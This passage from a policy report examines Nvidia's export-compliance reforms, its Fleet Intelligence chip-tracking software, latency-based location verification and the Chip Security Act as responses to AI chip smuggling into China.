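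The board's audit committee had previously been responsible for export compliance. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren wrote that it was unclear whether reports of diversion had led the board to look at how Nvidia vetted its customers.

On 30 November, a week after Huang's return, Nvidia announced changes to its management:

- A chief compliance officer will oversee compliance across the company, including export controls, and report to both the chief executive and the board.
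- The chief security officer will report directly to the chief executive. The job already existed, and only the reporting line is new.
- A vice president for global intelligence will report to the chief executive and lead a new national security team. The team will test the security risks of products, services and customers, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

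All three therefore answer to Huang, who did not tell the board about a relationship with the head of a customer under investigation. Nvidia had earlier planned for the compliance chief to report through a committee, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told Reuters that reporting to both the chief executive and the board is normal, but that the critical question is "which reporting line carries the authority to hire ...". Nvidia did not respond when Reuters asked why the posts report to Huang. If Huang sets the compliance chief's pay, that person will find it hard to block a sale Huang wants, even with access to the board.

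The compliance post would also give Nvidia a single person in charge of export compliance, which it had lacked. But the post was still empty in early December, when Nvidia hired the search firm Russell Reynolds to find candidates (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia hires Russell Reynolds to find its first chief compliance officer*).

### Nvidia's programme against BIS's guidelines

BIS's 2017 export compliance guidelines list eight elements of an effective programme. The guidelines are advisory, so a company can leave one out without breaking a rule, but BIS considers the quality of a company's programme when it sets a penalty.

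| Element | What Nvidia has announced or already had |
|---|---|
| Commitment from management | A board committee and a compliance chief |
| Risk assessment | A national security team under the vice president for global intelligence |
| Export authorisation (deciding which sales need a licence, and screening the parties) | An existing trade compliance team, and a promise to apply the new remote access rules worldwide |
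| Record-keeping | No new measure, although Huang routinely deletes messages |
| Training | More training, without details |
| Audits | Checks at customers' sites, but no announced outside audit of Nvidia itself |
| Handling violations and correcting their causes | No announced procedure |
| A compliance manual | None that is public |

Nvidia's changes mostly set out who is responsible for compliance, with much less detail on how anyone will find out whether the programme works. The committee's outside experts will advise it, which is different from testing a sample of past sales and reporting the failures. Nvidia does not appear to have promised to publish results, such as how many site visits it makes or how many chips it fails to find. It also does not have to send audit reports to BIS, whereas Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials must do so under their settlements.

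Smugglers could learn from a detailed public report which sites Nvidia visits. But annual totals would reveal very little, and they would let outsiders check statements like Huang's claim that Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips.

### Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers could choose to install. A program on the customer's servers reads each chip's power use, temperature, workload and errors, and sends the readings to an online portal that Nvidia hosts. The customer can use the portal to see all its chips, grouped by site. The software also uses cryptography to verify that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays. The service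 is free, and Nvidia has published the program's source code.

Since 30 November, Nvidia has required "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are companies, many of them new, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Earlier that month, a report said that South-East Asian cloud providers would have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the purpose as proving where the chips are.

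Nvidia presents the software as a way for customers to verify their chips' identity and location "for BIS audits". That suggests BIS would see the data only when it audits a customer. Nvidia could see much more because it hosts the portal. It does not appear to have said publicly whether its compliance staff will monitor the readings, or what they must do if a chip disappears. This matters legally because a company that holds data showing that chips have moved will struggle to deny that it knew.

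The requirement would have covered Megaspeed, but it leaves out American cloud companies, and apparently also server makers and businesses that buy chips for their own use. A buyer could avoid it by claiming to be one of these. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Estimates like this are very uncertain because researchers have to guess the amount of undetected smuggling from the known cases.

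Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. But he worried that the new rules as a whole could end up "vilifying an entire region", since customers who had already passed screening now faced more checks.

### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

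A chip's owner can lie about where it is, and someone can fake GPS signals. The delay in a chip's reply is harder to fake, since no signal travels faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that checks based on this delay were the most promising approach. They would be much less precise than GPS but precise enough to help enforce export controls.

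A check works roughly as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied and that it had not prepared the answer earlier.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

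The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal travels both ways. In practice the chip is nearer, because light in optical fibre moves at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to 1,000 kilometres, and cables do not run straight. The formula also counts the time the chip takes to sign the number as travel time, so if signing takes 4 milliseconds, it overstates the distance by up to 600 kilometres.

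Suppose a cloud company says its chips are in Singapore when they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A server in Singapore cannot get a reply from Shenzhen in less than 17 milliseconds, however good the connection. If BIS accepts only replies within 5 milliseconds, the chips fail the check. Using a computer in Singapore to relay the messages wouldn't help, because the messages would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. To pass, the company would have to extract the secret key from each chip and install it in a machine in Singapore.

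The check is weaker close to China. Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is about 250 kilometres from Taipei. A server in Taipei could rule out Fuzhou only if the chip's reply came within 1.7 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signing or ordinary network delay. Using several servers helps, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance set by each server's reply time.

A late reply proves much less than a prompt one, because the chip may have moved or the network may just be busy. A missing reply is just as ambiguous. The owner may have switched the chip off, sent it for repair or kept it off the internet for security, or a smuggler may have disconnected it. Reply times can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't locate a missing one, so BIS or the seller would have to treat prolonged silence as a red flag and make the owner explain it.

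### Tests and ways to cheat

The published tests are encouraging, but they used ordinary computers on the internet. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service, focused on the United States, that used delays to locate internet addresses to within 100 kilometres over a large part of the area it covered. A memo with the same title as the IAPS proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics and cites a 2022 experiment by Kohls and colleagues with a median error below 100 kilometres. It adds that accuracy depends on how densely the servers are spread.

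A location error of 100 kilometres doesn't matter much when checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it matters more in northern Vietnam, where a data centre could be within 150 kilometres of the Chinese border. Some of the regions where smuggling is a concern are also likely to have fewer servers than the United States.

Older methods of this kind were easy to cheat. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes attackers who could forge a location to within a few tens of kilometres of the place they chose. They delayed some messages, and made others appear faster by interfering with standard network tools that do not protect their timing measurements. A signed reply to a random number prevents attackers from making messages appear faster. They can still add delay, but that only makes the chip look further away, which does not help someone who wants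 it to appear close to a server in Singapore.

The secret key is the more serious weakness. If smugglers could copy keys easily, they could keep a stand-in at the approved site for every smuggled chip. Extracting a key from well-designed hardware is difficult, but a flaw in one model could expose the keys of every chip of that model already sold.

Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed five kinds of verification: physical inspections, inspections by video, inspections by mail, inventory software, and geolocation by GPS or timed replies. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. GPS and inventory software both fell short on security. Fleet Intelligence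 has many of the same functions as inventory software, so its value against a determined smuggler will depend on how well its timing checks and signatures resist tampering.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" for AI chips under entry 3A090, and for computers containing them, before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. A company that finds its own violation can now generally choose whether to tell BIS.

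The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require covered chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible when the bill becomes law. The mechanism could be hardware, software or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories".

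The bill therefore leaves the most important decision to the Commerce Department. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options range from timed replies and facility inspections to attestations by companies. If the department accepted attestations alone, the law would add little to BIS's 2025 guidance, which already recommends collecting signed statements. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, and a data centre that knows the date can prepare before the inspectors arrive. The one-year deadline seems achievable, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that the government could introduce in about that time.

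In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted differently in technical discussions, saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Its decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for Nvidia's own recent chips.

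By February 2026 the bill had nine sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026). GeoComply sells location verification, so it stands to gain from the bill it recommends.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which includes the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

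If the final wording matches the March version, the requirement will apply to chips exported or transferred after it takes effect, which could be as late as December 2027. Chips already in foreign data centres would be covered only if someone moved or resold them.

### Security and distrust

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, raised the technical objection that any hidden control built into a chip helps hackers, because others will eventually find it. This argument is strong against a "kill switch" that shuts chips down remotely, since an attacker who gained control of it could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers.

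The objection is much weaker against timed replies, because the chip only has to sign a number, which gives the server no power over it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, answers that the software would not reveal what models a chip is training or what data it is processing, and that companies like Nvidia already collect far more revealing operational data about their customers. Both points are fair, but any extra program that answers messages from the internet can contain mistakes. Nvidia has published Fleet Intelligence's code, so customers can at least look for them.

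Distrust can affect sales even if it is unjustified. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and the regulator published no evidence. Beijing was also encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a commercial reason to raise concerns about Nvidia's.

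Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) makes clear that these devices were hidden in the shipments, not built into the chips. That distinction may not reassure a foreign buyer much. An honest customer should worry less about open tracking, with published code and a clear limit on what it reports, than about a device they were never told about.

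Supporters also expect tracking to increase exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without it, BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and generous approvals that let smugglers flourish. But the March provisions don't require BIS to approve more sales in return for better tracking. Sales to a Singaporean data centre company, for example, still need a licence even if every chip it already has responds to tracking checks on time.

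### What inspectors can and cannot cover

In the middle of the decade, BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered most of South-East Asia. The agency completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across all kinds of controlled goods. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

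A visit can still be very effective if the inspector chooses which servers to open. Suppose a data centre should hold 2,000 chips and 200 are missing. An inspector who looks for 20 of them at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If only 20 of the 2,000 are missing, the chance falls to about 18%. Spot checks are therefore good at catching large diversions but often miss small, steady ones. They also depend on the host's cooperation, as Nvidia's staff found with Megaspeed's crates.

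The CSET researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This result depends on the costs and detection rates the researchers assumed, and nobody has yet run timed checks on AI chips at a national scale. Feldgoise still regards inspections as a useful supplement. BIS's few officers could use timed replies to choose which of several hundred data centres to visit, and an inspector could then establish whether a chip that had not replied was broken, in storage or gone.

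Huang told senators on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. A chipmaker needs help from customs officers and foreign police to recover a missing server, but it can notice on its own that a customer's chips have stopped responding, and it can stop supplying that customer.

### A chip in the right place

Location checks would not have flagged the Blackwell chips in Jakarta that the Shanghai company INF Tech used remotely, because the chips were where the seller said they would be. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection about servers in Singapore.

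Smuggling and remote access are separate problems, and the Chip Security Act addresses only smuggling. Tracking could still help with smuggling even if it doesn't prevent remote access, but better tracking may increase demand for rented chips. If moving servers into China becomes riskier, a Chinese developer has more reason to leave them in Malaysia and log in remotely.

Fleet Intelligence could help a little with rented chips. Its count of the chips at each site would help check a provider against BIS's threshold for Chinese customers. Its workload readings might show thousands of chips running at full power for weeks, as in a large training run, but would not show who had ordered the run.
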